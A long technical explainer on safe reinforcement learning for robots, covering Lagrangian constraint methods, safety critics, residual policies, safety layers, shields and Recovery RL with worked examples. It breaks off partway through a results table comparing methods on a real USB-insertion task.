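# Safe reinforcement learning with a pre-trained baseline policy and a separate safety correction policy

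## Learning under a risk limit when every trial is expensive

Safe reinforcement learning is a field of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error while its designers keep the risk of harm below a limit. Much of the research concerns robots, since a robot that experiments freely can break itself or things near it. One family of methods divides the work between two policies. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to an action. The baseline policy, which is often trained beforehand, does the task with little or no regard for safety. The safety correction policy changes or replaces the baseline's actions when they would be too risky. It is more common to train a single policy to do both jobs, and the argument for splitting them is that a single policy runs into difficulties.

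### A robot arm, a cup and a vase

Suppose a robot arm has to push a cup across a table to a mark, and a vase stands in between. The state is the position and velocity of the gripper, the cup and the vase at one moment. An action is a small movement of the gripper. After each action the arm receives a reward, a number that measures success at the task, for example −1 at every step until the cup reaches the mark and 0 once it is there. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. The arm's first movements are mostly random, and the learning algorithm gradually shifts the policy towards those that led to more reward. The arm also has to explore, which means trying movements that currently look worse, because a few of them will turn out to be better. Most collisions that break the vase happen during this exploration.

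That reward does not depend on the vase. In *Safety Correction from Baseline*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022) simulated nearly the same scene, with an arm pushing a cube to a target past a movable block. The policy they trained on reward alone took the shortest path, regardless of the block. A safe policy only needed to curve that path slightly.

A value function gives the expected total reward from a state onwards under a given policy. The Q function does the same for a state and a first action, so it can be used to rank the arm's possible actions. Both usually multiply future rewards by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. A smaller γ makes the policy more short-sighted. Discounting has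 a much larger effect when it is used to measure risk, as discussed below.

### What a trial costs

In a simulator, breaking a vase does no real damage and the next episode starts at once. On a real robot, the first constraint is time. Most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions to produce a usable policy, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), and those interactions wear out the hardware. At ten actions a second, ten million steps would take more than eleven days of continuous motion.

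*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot learning to take a carton of milk out of a fridge. If it tips the carton over, a person must wipe up the milk and replace the carton, and the robot gathers no experience until they finish. A violation, meaning an event that breaks a safety constraint, therefore takes time away from learning. Some damage is also hard to undo, which was a risk in the paper's physical experiments because they used a surgical research robot with expensive, delicate arms.

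The remaining burden is human supervision, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) set out to reduce in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*. In tasks such as inserting a plug, the robot receives a reward only on success, and random movement almost never succeeds. An earlier method, HIL-SERL, has a person watch the robot throughout training and correct it when it goes wrong. Liu and colleagues replaced that person with automatic interventions that pull the arm back towards one recorded demonstration. Their robots learned two insertion tasks in 8 minutes each and three hanging tasks in 25 to 35 minutes, and then succeeded in 50 of 50 test episodes on every task. After the same training time, a version without interventions, which started from 20 demonstrations, succeeded in 20 of 50 episodes on USB insertion and none on plug insertion.

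So not every robot task needs millions of interactions. Good guidance can cut training time to minutes, at least when the objects start in the same place each time, as they did in this comparison. A person still had to mark the successes by hand.

### Putting a number on the limit

A Markov decision process is the formal version of the cup example: states, actions, rewards, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process adds a second signal, the cost, which must stay below a limit. Thananjeyan and colleagues use the simplest possible cost, c = 1 in a state that violates a constraint and c = 0 everywhere else. The problem then reads:

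maximise the expected total reward, subject to risk ≤ ε

Here ε is the risk threshold. A 0-or-1 cost is practical because recognising a toppled vase is much easier than writing a formula for how dangerous each gripper position is.

The usual risk limit caps the expected total cost of an episode, not the probability that something goes wrong. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out how the two are related. Without discounting, if the expected number of unsafe steps in an episode is at most δ, then the probability of any unsafe step is also at most δ. The converse is not true. Suppose an arm leans on the vase for 50 steps in one episode out of 100 and takes no unsafe steps in the other 99. It averages 0.5 unsafe steps per episode, ten times a cap of 0.05, although its probability of a violation is only 1%. The two measures agree if the episode ends at the first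 violation, because no episode can then contain more than one.

Zhang and colleagues instead require each time step to be safe with probability 0.95, which allows an average of 25 violating steps per 500-step episode of their walking task. A 5% limit may therefore permit very different amounts of damage in different papers.

### One policy for both aims

The standard way to solve a constrained problem with a single policy is the Lagrange multiplier method, which folds the constraint into the training objective:

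task loss + λ · (risk − ε)

The task loss is low when the policy earns a lot of reward, and the multiplier λ sets how much weight risk gets relative to that loss. Training alternates between updating the policy to lower the whole expression at the current λ and updating λ itself. λ rises in proportion to the excess while risk is above ε, and falls, though never below zero, while risk is below ε. If λ starts at zero, the arm first learns to push the cup straight through the vase. Collisions then raise λ until the expression is lower for a detour than for a crash. In principle, training settles on the shortest path that respects the limit.

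The multiplier λ tends to oscillate before it settles, and the agent violates its constraints during these swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) compares the update of λ to a controller that reacts only to accumulated past error, and therefore responds late and overshoots. The paper adds one term for the present error and another for its rate of change, which reduced the oscillation but did not eliminate the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a more general controller for the same purpose, tested only in simulation. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), the basic Lagrangian method does not guarantee strict constraint satisfaction until training has converged. The survey contrasts it with Constrained Policy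 Optimization, a 2017 algorithm that restricts every policy update so that the constraint should still hold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues object that this algorithm requires heavy computation and relies on approximations that introduce errors.

Even with a better controller, the two aims would still conflict during exploration. The arm must try many movements to find out how to push a cup, but to stay safe it must keep to movements already known to be harmless, and early in training there are hardly any. If λ is high at that stage, the arm may learn to protect the vase by keeping still, and it will then never discover the reward for moving the cup. If λ is low, it learns to push but breaks vases in the process. Both aims affect the same network, so changing λ can also disturb what the arm has learned about pushing.

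The starting value of λ therefore matters a great deal. When Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned a Lagrangian method to compare with their own, the best starting value ranged from 10 on one task to 5,000 on another. Each candidate value requires another training run, which is a nuisance in a simulator but means more collisions on a robot.

### The safety critic

The formula for the Lagrange method contains a term for risk, and something has to estimate it. A safety critic is a learned function that takes a state and an action and estimates the risk of future violations. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, define it by a recursion, and Thananjeyan and colleagues use the same one:

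Q_risk = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk at the next step]

If the present state is a violation, c is 1, the second term is zero and the risk is 1. Otherwise c is 0, and the risk is the average risk at the next step (written E) multiplied by a discount factor γ_risk. Training needs only recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, the next state and a label for whether a violation occurred. The algorithm computes the right-hand side from the critic's current estimate for the next step and moves the left-hand side slightly towards it. Over many passes, high risk estimates spread backwards from the violation to the actions that led to it.

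How far back it spreads depends on γ_risk. Suppose the arm is on a course that will certainly hit the vase. The critic's correct output is then γ_risk raised to the number of steps that remain:

| Steps until the certain violation | γ_risk = 0.9 | γ_risk = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.216 |
| 11 | 0.314 | 0.004 |
| 12 | 0.282 | 0.002 |

The first critic's risk estimate crosses the 0.3 threshold eleven steps before impact. The second critic's estimate crosses it only two steps before impact, which may be too late to stop a moving arm.

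The output also combines how likely a violation is with how soon it would happen. At γ_risk = 0.9, a score of 0.3 could mean a certain collision between eleven and twelve steps away or a 41% chance of a collision in three steps. The score equals the probability of ever violating the constraint only if γ_risk is 1 and episodes end at the first violation. Setting γ_risk close to 1 brings the score closer to that probability, but Thananjeyan and colleagues found that at high values the estimated risk spread across the whole map of their navigation tasks until safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. They settled on values from 0.5 to 0.85, with thresholds from 0.05 to 0.35. According to the table's calculation, these settings trigger the correction policy between two and eight steps before a certain violation.

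The recursive risk estimate also depends on the policy, because the risk at the next step is averaged over the actions the policy will take there. A careful policy can walk away from an edge where a random one would fall. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that a critic trained on all past data, including early attempts, will overestimate the risk of cautious actions that were followed by reckless ones. They therefore trained the critic on episodes in which it had already blocked the riskiest actions. Underestimating risk is more dangerous, so Thananjeyan and colleagues trained two safety critics and used the higher of the two estimates.

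A safety critic can supply the penalty term for a single policy. It can also screen each proposed action before the robot moves, so the baseline policy can stay unchanged while another policy takes over in risky situations.

### Getting more out of each trial

On-policy methods learn only from actions the current policy chose, so they need fresh data after every update. Off-policy methods can learn from stored experience from any source, including older policies and human demonstrations. This makes them better suited to expensive trials and lets two policies learn from the same records. However, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that off-policy methods suffer from biased value estimates, while on-policy methods update more stably but need more samples. Zhang and colleagues ran Lagrangian methods of both kinds on a simulated four-legged robot. The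 on-policy methods took 10 million steps to converge, while the off-policy method took 6 million but ended with about half the reward.

Offline data are experience or demonstrations recorded before the policy starts to act. They may come from another task, a human operator, or deliberate collisions under supervision. Such collisions can teach a safety critic to recognize a crash before online learning begins.

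Behaviour cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to copy recorded actions. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot learning library, notes that this method needs no reward function and reduces the risks of exploration. Its main weakness, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), is covariate shift. A small copying error takes the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, where the next error is likely to be larger.

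### Safe when finished or safe while learning

Papers use "safe reinforcement learning" to mean both learning a policy that is safe once training ends and staying safe during training. A robot that breaks forty vases while learning and none afterwards meets only the first goal. Most benchmarks score only that goal, by comparing the reward and cost of the final policy, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) describes. Averaging the cost over all of training measures the second goal, but fifty scattered touches and one long crash can have the same average, so the paper also measures the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps.

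Whether a method appears safe can depend on whether violations are counted throughout training or only at the end. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a task in which a simulated humanoid must respect a speed limit. Every method satisfied the limit at the end of training, but all except one exceeded it earlier in training. Some violations are hard to avoid when a method starts with no knowledge of the constraint, because it has to break the constraint to learn where it lies. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) reports that a tighter cost budget at the start of training made the initial burst of violations smaller but did not remove it.

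Prior knowledge can move that burst of failures to a setting where they do less harm. Srinivasan and colleagues want the constraint to hold throughout training on the target task, so they first let the robot fail where failure can be tolerated, such as in a simulator or while moving slowly with a person present. Recovery policies, which take over from the baseline near danger, are also meant to reduce violations during learning. The two-agent method of Zhang and colleagues, which derives a safe policy from an unsafe baseline, is meant to make the final policy safe. They say they study learning "safety" rather than learning "safely", and a low collision rate in their final results is no evidence that a real arm could have trained that way without breaking anything.

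## Correcting one action at a time

Between late 2017 and 2019, researchers separately developed the main parts of the later two-policy designs. Some added a learned correction to an existing controller to improve its performance. Others blocked or changed unsafe actions, whichever policy proposed them. The methods differ most in what their designers had to supply before the robot could start learning.

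### Adding a correction to an existing controller

Many robot tasks already have a controller that works some of the time. Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, kept such a controller and trained a neural network to output a residual, which is a correction that the robot adds to the controller's action:

executed action = controller's action + residual

If the controller moves the gripper 3 cm forward and the residual is 1 cm to the left, the gripper moves diagonally. The network learns the residual from the task reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. Training changes only the residual, so the controller can be any program, including a hand-written one.

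Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the network to zero before training, so the residual is zero in every state and the robot at first behaves exactly as the controller does. Starting from the controller's behavior saves the most trials when rewards are rare. In one simulated task, an arm with noisy position readings had to pick up a hook and drag a block to a target, and received a reward only if it succeeded. Learning from scratch failed, but the handwritten controller succeeded in about 15% of episodes, which provided rewards to learn from. Adding the residual raised the success rate to about 80%.

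The saving was smaller on easier tasks. In simple pushing, the residual reached 90% success with about a tenth of the samples that learning from scratch needed, but both methods took about equally long to become nearly perfect. To find out how much of the benefit came from better exploration, Silver and colleagues also tested a policy that learned from scratch but took some of its exploratory actions from the controller. It generally performed about midway between the other two methods. They attribute the rest of the benefit to the good starting point and to the correction being easier to learn than the whole task.

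Even with the residual starting at zero, success rates dropped early in training before recovering, because the Q function guiding the updates was still inaccurate and made the residual worse. Training the Q function alone for longer first made the drop smaller. The drop is harmless in a simulator, but on a robot it could mean a period of extra collisions.

Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, independently developed the same idea and tested it on a real robot arm. The arm had to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without tipping them over. The hand-designed controller succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they were misaligned. Adding the learned residual raised the misaligned result to 15 of 20 after about three hours of training, or 8,000 samples. Reinforcement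 learning without the controller learned more slowly and explored a wider range of states, which could be dangerous on hardware, according to the paper.

Besides the controller, this experiment needed a carefully built camera system to report the positions and angles of the blocks. Its reward included a penalty for tilting the blocks, so the residual learned to avoid one kind of damage. However, the penalty was only one weighted term in the reward and set no limit on how often a block could fall. No component checked the combined action before the arm executed it, so a residual can turn a safe action into a collision. Residuals trained specifically for safety came later and are discussed below, as are residuals on large robot models.

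The original formulation also assumed that the controller always gives the same action in the same state. Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation* that many policies trained on demonstrations don't do this. They trained the Q function on the combined action instead, and at first applied the residual only where the baseline was uncertain. Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) still use the zero start in *Res-HIL* to correct frozen policies on real insertion and cable tasks.

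### Moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, corrected actions for safety. Their safety layer is a short calculation between the policy and the robot. It applies to a measurable quantity that must stay below a limit C, such as a temperature or the closeness of a gripper to a vase. The layer predicts the value of this quantity, the cost, one step ahead:

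next cost ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the present cost and a is the proposed action, a list with one number for each direction of movement. The list g gives how much each part of the action raises the cost. The dot product g·a multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. A small neural network outputs g for each state, so the same action can have different effects in different states.

If the predicted cost is above C, the layer looks for the closest action that brings it down to C. The most direct way to reduce the prediction is to move the action straight against g, so the answer has the form a − λg. Setting its predicted cost equal to C and solving for λ gives:

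a* = a − max(0, (c + g·a − C)/(g·g))·g

The maximum with zero leaves an action unchanged if it is already within the limit.

Suppose the gripper's current closeness to the vase is c = 0.2 and the limit is C = 0.4. Moving towards the vase raises the cost and moving sideways does not, so g = (0.5, 0). The policy proposes a = (0.8, 0.3).

1. The predicted cost is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is 0.2 over the limit.
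2. Since g·g = 0.25, λ = 0.2/0.25 = 0.8.
3. The correction is 0.8 × (0.5, 0) = (0.4, 0).
4. The corrected action is a* = (0.8, 0.3) − (0.4, 0) = (0.4, 0.3).

The gripper moves half as far towards the vase and keeps all of its sideways movement. The number λ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the safety layer computes it separately for each action instead of adjusting it during training.

The formula handles only one constraint at a time. If the gripper is between a vase and a wall, a correction away from the vase could push the gripper into the wall. Dalal and colleagues argue that usually only the nearest obstacle matters. For two obstacles that interact, they suggest treating the smaller of the two distances as a single quantity.

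The safety layer needs limits on measurable quantities and a log of states, actions and next states. The log can come from any source, even an unknown policy. For each task, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions. Variety in this data mattered more than prediction accuracy. When they repeated one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

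The safety layer was tested on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the boundaries. Over ten training runs per task, there were no violations with the layer in the test episodes that followed each training episode. Using a reward penalty near the boundaries instead led to many violations at all six penalty distances tested. In the spaceship tasks, only the version with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting a wall, which ended the episode.

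The count of zero excludes failures during data collection. Those random episodes ended whenever the ball or spaceship crossed a boundary, so some failures probably happened then instead of during training. An operator could avoid them by using logs from a working system instead of random episodes. The tasks also had simple geometry and no objects to push. Zhang and colleagues later tested a safety layer on a pushing task, discussed below.

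### When stopping takes several steps

A one-step prediction is not enough for a robot with momentum. Suppose the gripper is moving towards the vase at 4 cm per step and can slow down by only 1 cm per step. Even if it brakes at once, it travels another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cm. If the vase is 5 cm away, a collision is already unavoidable, but the one-step prediction puts the gripper 1 cm short of the vase, so a safety layer without a margin lets it continue at full speed.

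*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a violation but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. In the paper's example, a car is approaching a pedestrian, and the system has to look ahead for as long as the car takes to stop.

A better one-step model would not solve this. *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization* (Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the controller knows the system perfectly. The state is two numbers, and the first must stay below 1. At each step, the first number becomes half of itself plus the second number, and the action sets the new value of the second. The system starts at 1/2 and 0. An action of 1 changes the state to 1/4 and 1, which is safe. At the next step, the first number becomes 1/8 + 1 = 9/8, which is above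 the limit, whatever action the controller takes.

Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that their goal may be unattainable where actions have long-term effects. They allowed for momentum by starting corrections early, 0.1 units from the walls for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship, in spaces about 1 unit wide. In the vase example, a margin of just over 6 cm would be enough, but a gripper moving at 8 cm per step would need 28 cm to stop. A fixed margin has to suit the highest speed, so it keeps a slow gripper unnecessarily far from the vase. The formula also puts no bound on the correction, which may require harder braking than the motors can deliver.

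In 2019, *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* applied the safety layer's projection to a limit on the cost of a whole trajectory. The method starts from a policy that already meets the limit and divides the unused part of the limit among the steps. If the limit is 10, the policy's expected discounted cost is 4 and the discount factor is 0.99, each action may add (1 − 0.99) × (10 − 4) = 0.06 to the expected cost. The projection then adjusts any action that would add more. This accounts for later consequences, but it requires a safe starting policy and a good estimate of that policy's long-term cost.

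### Blocking actions with a formal model

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, worked out the irrecoverable states before training. The designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "at the next step", and supply a coarse, finite-state model of the environment. An algorithm then treats safety as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the worst possible events could force a violation. The resulting shield blocks any action that could lead to one of those states.

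One example is a water tank whose level must stay below 100 litres. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and there may be no outflow. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds to limit wear. Opening it can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. A check that looked only one second ahead would allow opening it at 97 litres. The game for this tank had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

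A shield can give the learning algorithm a list of permitted actions, or it can replace unsafe actions after they are proposed. Replacement also works with a policy that has finished training, so it suits a fixed baseline. During training, the designers can either penalise an action that the shield replaced or give it the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

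In a simulated driving task, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In an Atari submarine game, the shield enforced its rules without changing the score.

These guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. An engineer can state the maximum flow through a valve, but it is much harder to list every way a cup might slide or a vase might topple. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, and argue that a model is unavoidable when the safe actions depend on the state. According to the survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), such methods also require expert knowledge of verification. In its benchmarks, replacing unsafe actions worked better than moving them to the nearest safe action or restricting the list of choices. The nearest safe action lies exactly on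 the limit, so a small numerical error can make it unsafe.

### Learning the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) used experience instead of a formal model. They trained a forward policy to do the task and a reset policy to return everything to its starting position. They reasoned that an action is safe if the robot can undo it.

Before the robot executes a forward action, the reset policy's Q function scores it. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the score is roughly the probability that the robot can reset successfully. When the score is below a threshold, the robot skips the action and the reset policy takes over, which the paper calls an early abort. An arm pushing a cup towards the edge of a table would at first turn back early. As the reset policy improved, the arm could safely push the cup further. Both policies learn from the same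 stored experience.

The method mainly aimed to save people from having to put objects back after each attempt. In a simulated puck-pushing task, it eventually earned the same reward as conventional training with half as many manual resets, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated runner near a cliff needed about a tenth of the resets and ended with a higher reward. The method needed reliable estimates, so most experiments used 20 Q functions and aborted if any gave a low score. In the puck task, a version with a single Q function failed to learn and still needed many resets.

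The designers had to supply a reward for returning to the start and a way to detect that the robot had arrived, which is harder with real sensors than in a simulator. The task also needed at least one successful outcome that the robot could undo. In a small grid world with two equally rewarded goals, the reset policy kept the forward policy away from the irreversible goal. The reset policy would also interfere with a task such as cracking an egg, where the goal itself is irreversible.

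Eysenbach and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, and they note that the robot cannot learn to avoid a danger until it has met that danger or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. Nine years later, a new benchmark, *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), still addressed learning without manual resets. A full reset is also wasteful for a robot that only needs to avoid a vase, because an early abort sends the arm back to its starting position even when a short detour would have been enough.

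## Switching to a recovery policy near danger

Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., released 2020, published 2021) replaces the full resets of Leave no Trace with a short retreat from danger. Its baseline, called the task policy, learns only from the task reward. A separate recovery policy takes over completely when the estimated risk is too high and hands control back once the risk has fallen. Recovery RL needs recorded examples of violations, but not the formal model that a shield requires.

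### How control passes between the two policies

Before the robot starts on the task, the designers train a safety critic and the recovery policy on the recorded violations. The robot then repeats the same cycle at every step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of taking that action in the present state.
3. If the estimate is no higher than the threshold, the robot executes the proposal. Otherwise it executes an action from the recovery policy.
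4. The robot records what followed, including any violation.
5. The learning algorithm updates the task policy, the recovery policy and the safety critic.

Suppose the threshold is 0.3 and the gripper is close to the vase. The task policy proposes a push straight ahead, which the critic scores at 0.45, so the recovery policy backs the gripper away. At the next step the task policy proposes another push, which the critic scores at 0.2 from the new position, so the robot executes it. A recovery has no minimum length, so it can last one step or many.

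The critic scores the action together with the state, so the robot can reject a push towards the vase and accept a sideways movement from the same spot. Thananjeyan and colleagues also considered a simpler critic that scores only states, with which recovery would start only after the robot had reached a risky state.

The risk estimate assumes that both policies continue to control the agent after the proposed action, so a good recovery policy lowers the estimate and lets the task policy operate closer to the vase.

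Control can pass back and forth between the task policy and the recovery policy many times. Thananjeyan and colleagues show this in a simulated maze on their project page. Early in training, the task policy heads straight for the goal despite the walls in the way, and the recovery policy repeatedly turns it back. Later, the task policy finds its way around the walls and rarely triggers a recovery. In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) used a similar pair of policies to train a real robot arm to insert a USB plug. They also report repeated switching near danger early in training, and list it as a limitation.

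### Training the task policy on its own proposals

When the recovery policy takes over, the algorithm records both the action the task policy proposed and the action the robot executed. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on the executed action, because it led to the next state. The task policy trains on its proposed action as if the robot had executed it, which Thananjeyan and colleagues call relabelling.

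Suppose the gripper is 5 cm from the vase and the task policy proposes moving 2 cm forward. The recovery policy moves it 1 cm back instead, and the arm receives the usual reward of −1 because the cup has not reached its mark. The algorithm stores two records:

| Used to train | State | Action | Next state | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy | 5 cm from vase | 2 cm forward | 6 cm from vase | reward −1 |
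| Critic and recovery policy | 5 cm from vase | 1 cm back | 6 cm from vase | no violation |

The first record accurately describes the altered environment in which the task policy operates, where trying to move forward near the vase takes the gripper backwards, although it is false as a description of the arm itself. Suppose a detour round the vase takes 10 steps from the 5 cm position and 11 from the 6 cm position. Ignoring discounting, starting the detour at once gives a return of −10, while proposing the forward movement first gives −1 − 11 = −12. The Q function can learn this difference from the relabelled records, and the task policy then shifts towards the detour.

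Without relabelling, the data would contain no example of the forward movement from that position. The movement's estimated Q value might then stay too high, such as −6 for a straight path to the mark. The task policy would keep proposing that movement, and the recovery policy would keep overriding it. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed relabelling in one simulated task, the robot rarely succeeded.

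Relabelling teaches the task policy only that a dangerous proposal earned less reward, not that it was dangerous. If a recovery movement helps with the task, the task policy may learn to trigger it by proposing dangerous actions. The safety critic and the recovery policy therefore have to stay in place after training, as a shield does. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved training in the benchmarks of *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

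Some systems work without relabelling. Shithil and Liu trained their task policy on the executed actions, and it still learned to insert the plug in most attempts. It started with 50 successful demonstrations, which may have made up for the missing information. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, accept relabelling for off-policy methods such as Recovery RL, but argue that it biases on-policy updates, which assume that the policy being trained produced all the recorded behaviour. Their algorithm leaves the steps controlled by the recovery policy out of the policy update, but still counts the rewards that followed.

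### Two kinds of recovery policy

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested two ways of choosing the recovery action. The model-free version is a neural network that outputs one action for each state. Training adjusts the network to lower the safety critic's score for that action. The network adds no random exploration of its own, because exploring widely near danger could cause the harm that the recovery policy is meant to prevent.

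The model-based version plans ahead. It learns a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action, and looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest total risk:

total risk = sum of Q_risk(predicted state, planned action) over the next H steps

The planning horizon H was 5 to 15 steps, depending on the task. For tasks without camera images, the planner samples 400 action sequences, predicts where each one leads and keeps the 40 with the lowest totals. It then samples new sequences near those 40 and repeats the process, for five rounds in total. The robot executes the first action of the best plan and plans again if the next proposal is also too risky. For tasks with camera images, the dynamics model works on a compressed version of each image.

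Both versions beat the earlier methods in the simulated navigation tasks, but only the planner clearly beat them in the two tasks that involved pulling a block from among others. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that planning compensates better for errors in the safety critic. This is plausible because the model-free policy is trained to find whichever action the critic scores lowest, so a single wrongly low score can make it choose a bad action. The planner adds up scores at several predicted states, so one such error matters less. However, it needs a dynamics model accurate enough to plan with, and far more computation at each step.

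### Recording violations in advance

The offline data need to include many different ways of violating the constraint, but they don't have to include any successes. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues placed the robot at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For the block tasks, they used a simple controller that moved the gripper towards the target block and added random noise close to it, so that blocks were likely to topple.

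| Task | Offline transitions | Transitions with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 |
| Image Maze | 20,000 | 3,466 |
| Object Extraction | 20,000 | 363 |
| Object Extraction with a moving obstacle | 20,000 | 896 |
| Obstacle avoidance on a real robot | 6,000 | 649 |

Recovery RL always pre-trains the safety part and usually trains the task policy from scratch, which reverses the order of training a baseline first and adding a safety correction later. Only in the block tasks, where random exploration would seldom lift the block, did Thananjeyan and colleagues give the task policy's Q function a head start, using 1,000 transitions from successful demonstrations.

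Deliberate violations can still cause damage on a real robot. In an earlier version of the paper, Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a person can make them gentle, for example by tipping a glass over slowly instead of knocking it off the table. Another way to reduce violations in the target environment is to collect most of them elsewhere. *MESA* (2021) first trains a safety critic on data from several other environments so that the critic can adapt quickly, then uses data from the new environment to adapt the critic and train a recovery policy.

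### Six simulated tasks

The simulated tests covered four navigation tasks and two block-lifting tasks. In the navigation tasks, a moving point had to reach a goal without hitting walls or obstacles, and in one of them the policy received only camera images. In Object Extraction, a gripper had to lift a red block without tilting any block by 15 degrees or more. The second block task was a harder version of this, with another arm that swung in and out of the workspace. Every violation ended the episode. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran each method ten times on each task.

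They compared Recovery RL with a policy that ignored the constraints and with five methods that train a single policy for both aims:

- a Lagrangian method, as described above;
- SQRL, which adds a filter on risky actions to the Lagrangian method;
- a version whose weight on risk falls to zero on a fixed schedule;
- a method that subtracts the critic's risk estimate from the reward;
- a method that subtracts a fixed penalty for each violation.

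The first four methods used the same type of pre-trained safety critic and the same offline data as Recovery RL. The fixed-penalty method used neither, so part of Recovery RL's lead over it may come from the extra data. The tuning may also have favoured Recovery RL, because Thananjeyan and colleagues chose the critic's discount factor and risk threshold to suit it, then applied the same values to the other methods. This kept the critics comparable, but different values might have suited the other methods better. They did, however, tune the other methods' penalty weights heavily.

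Recovery RL had the best balance of successes and violations on every task, with a score 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. It completed every task about as often as the next best method or more often, except in the task version with the moving arm. In Object Extraction, Recovery RL with the planner had the most successes and the fewest violations.

Separating the task policy from the recovery policy may also reduce the number of trials needed. Recovery RL reached high rewards in fewer episodes than the other methods on all tasks except the one with the moving arm. However, the reward curves leave out every episode that ended in a violation, so they measure the quality of the successful behaviour but not the robot time spent learning it.

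### What the ratio of successes to violations hides

The factor of 2 to 20 refers to one number, which Thananjeyan and colleagues calculate from running totals over all of training:

ratio = (successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Adding 1 to both totals avoids dividing by zero. It also makes the first few violations very influential, as some invented results show:

| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
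|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 100 |
| 99 | 1 | 50 |
| 99 | 9 | 10 |
| 999 | 9 | 100 |

A single violation halves the score of an otherwise perfect run. A robot that breaks nine vases can score as well as one that breaks none if it completes the task ten times as often, although users might not consider these results equally good. Without violations, the ratio grows with the number of episodes, so a large factor may partly reflect how long the experiment ran.

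The reported advantage in simulation also changed between versions. Thananjeyan and colleagues reported an advantage of 2 to 80 times in the 2020 version, which used three runs per task, and 2 to 20 times in a later version, which used ten. The lower figure is safer to quote because it stayed the same.

A light touch and a serious crash also count equally in the ratio, which leaves out the offline violations. This omission matters little when comparing methods that share the same offline data, but more when deciding whether to use Recovery RL at all, because the robot may have hit obstacles hundreds of times before the count begins.

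### Tests on real robots

Thananjeyan and colleagues ran their physical test on the da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot whose cables make its movements imprecise. The robot had to bring the tip of an instrument within 2 mm of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera. A separate neural network detected collisions from the robot's own readings. They ran each method three times.

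Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method, and it generally had both more successes and fewer violations. The robot comparison was narrower than the one in simulation. It included only the unconstrained policy and the Lagrangian method, not SQRL or the fixed penalty, and it tested only the model-free recovery policy. The 2020 version reported a 12-fold advantage on a second task, in which the instrument had to avoid an invisible zone instead of solid obstacles.

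The USB experiment of Shithil and Liu offers another comparison on hardware. One of their test methods combined a safety critic like SQRL's with a recovery policy trained on 200 human demonstrations of recoveries. Each method trained in three separate sessions of three hours:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task policy with no safety component | 56 | 71% |
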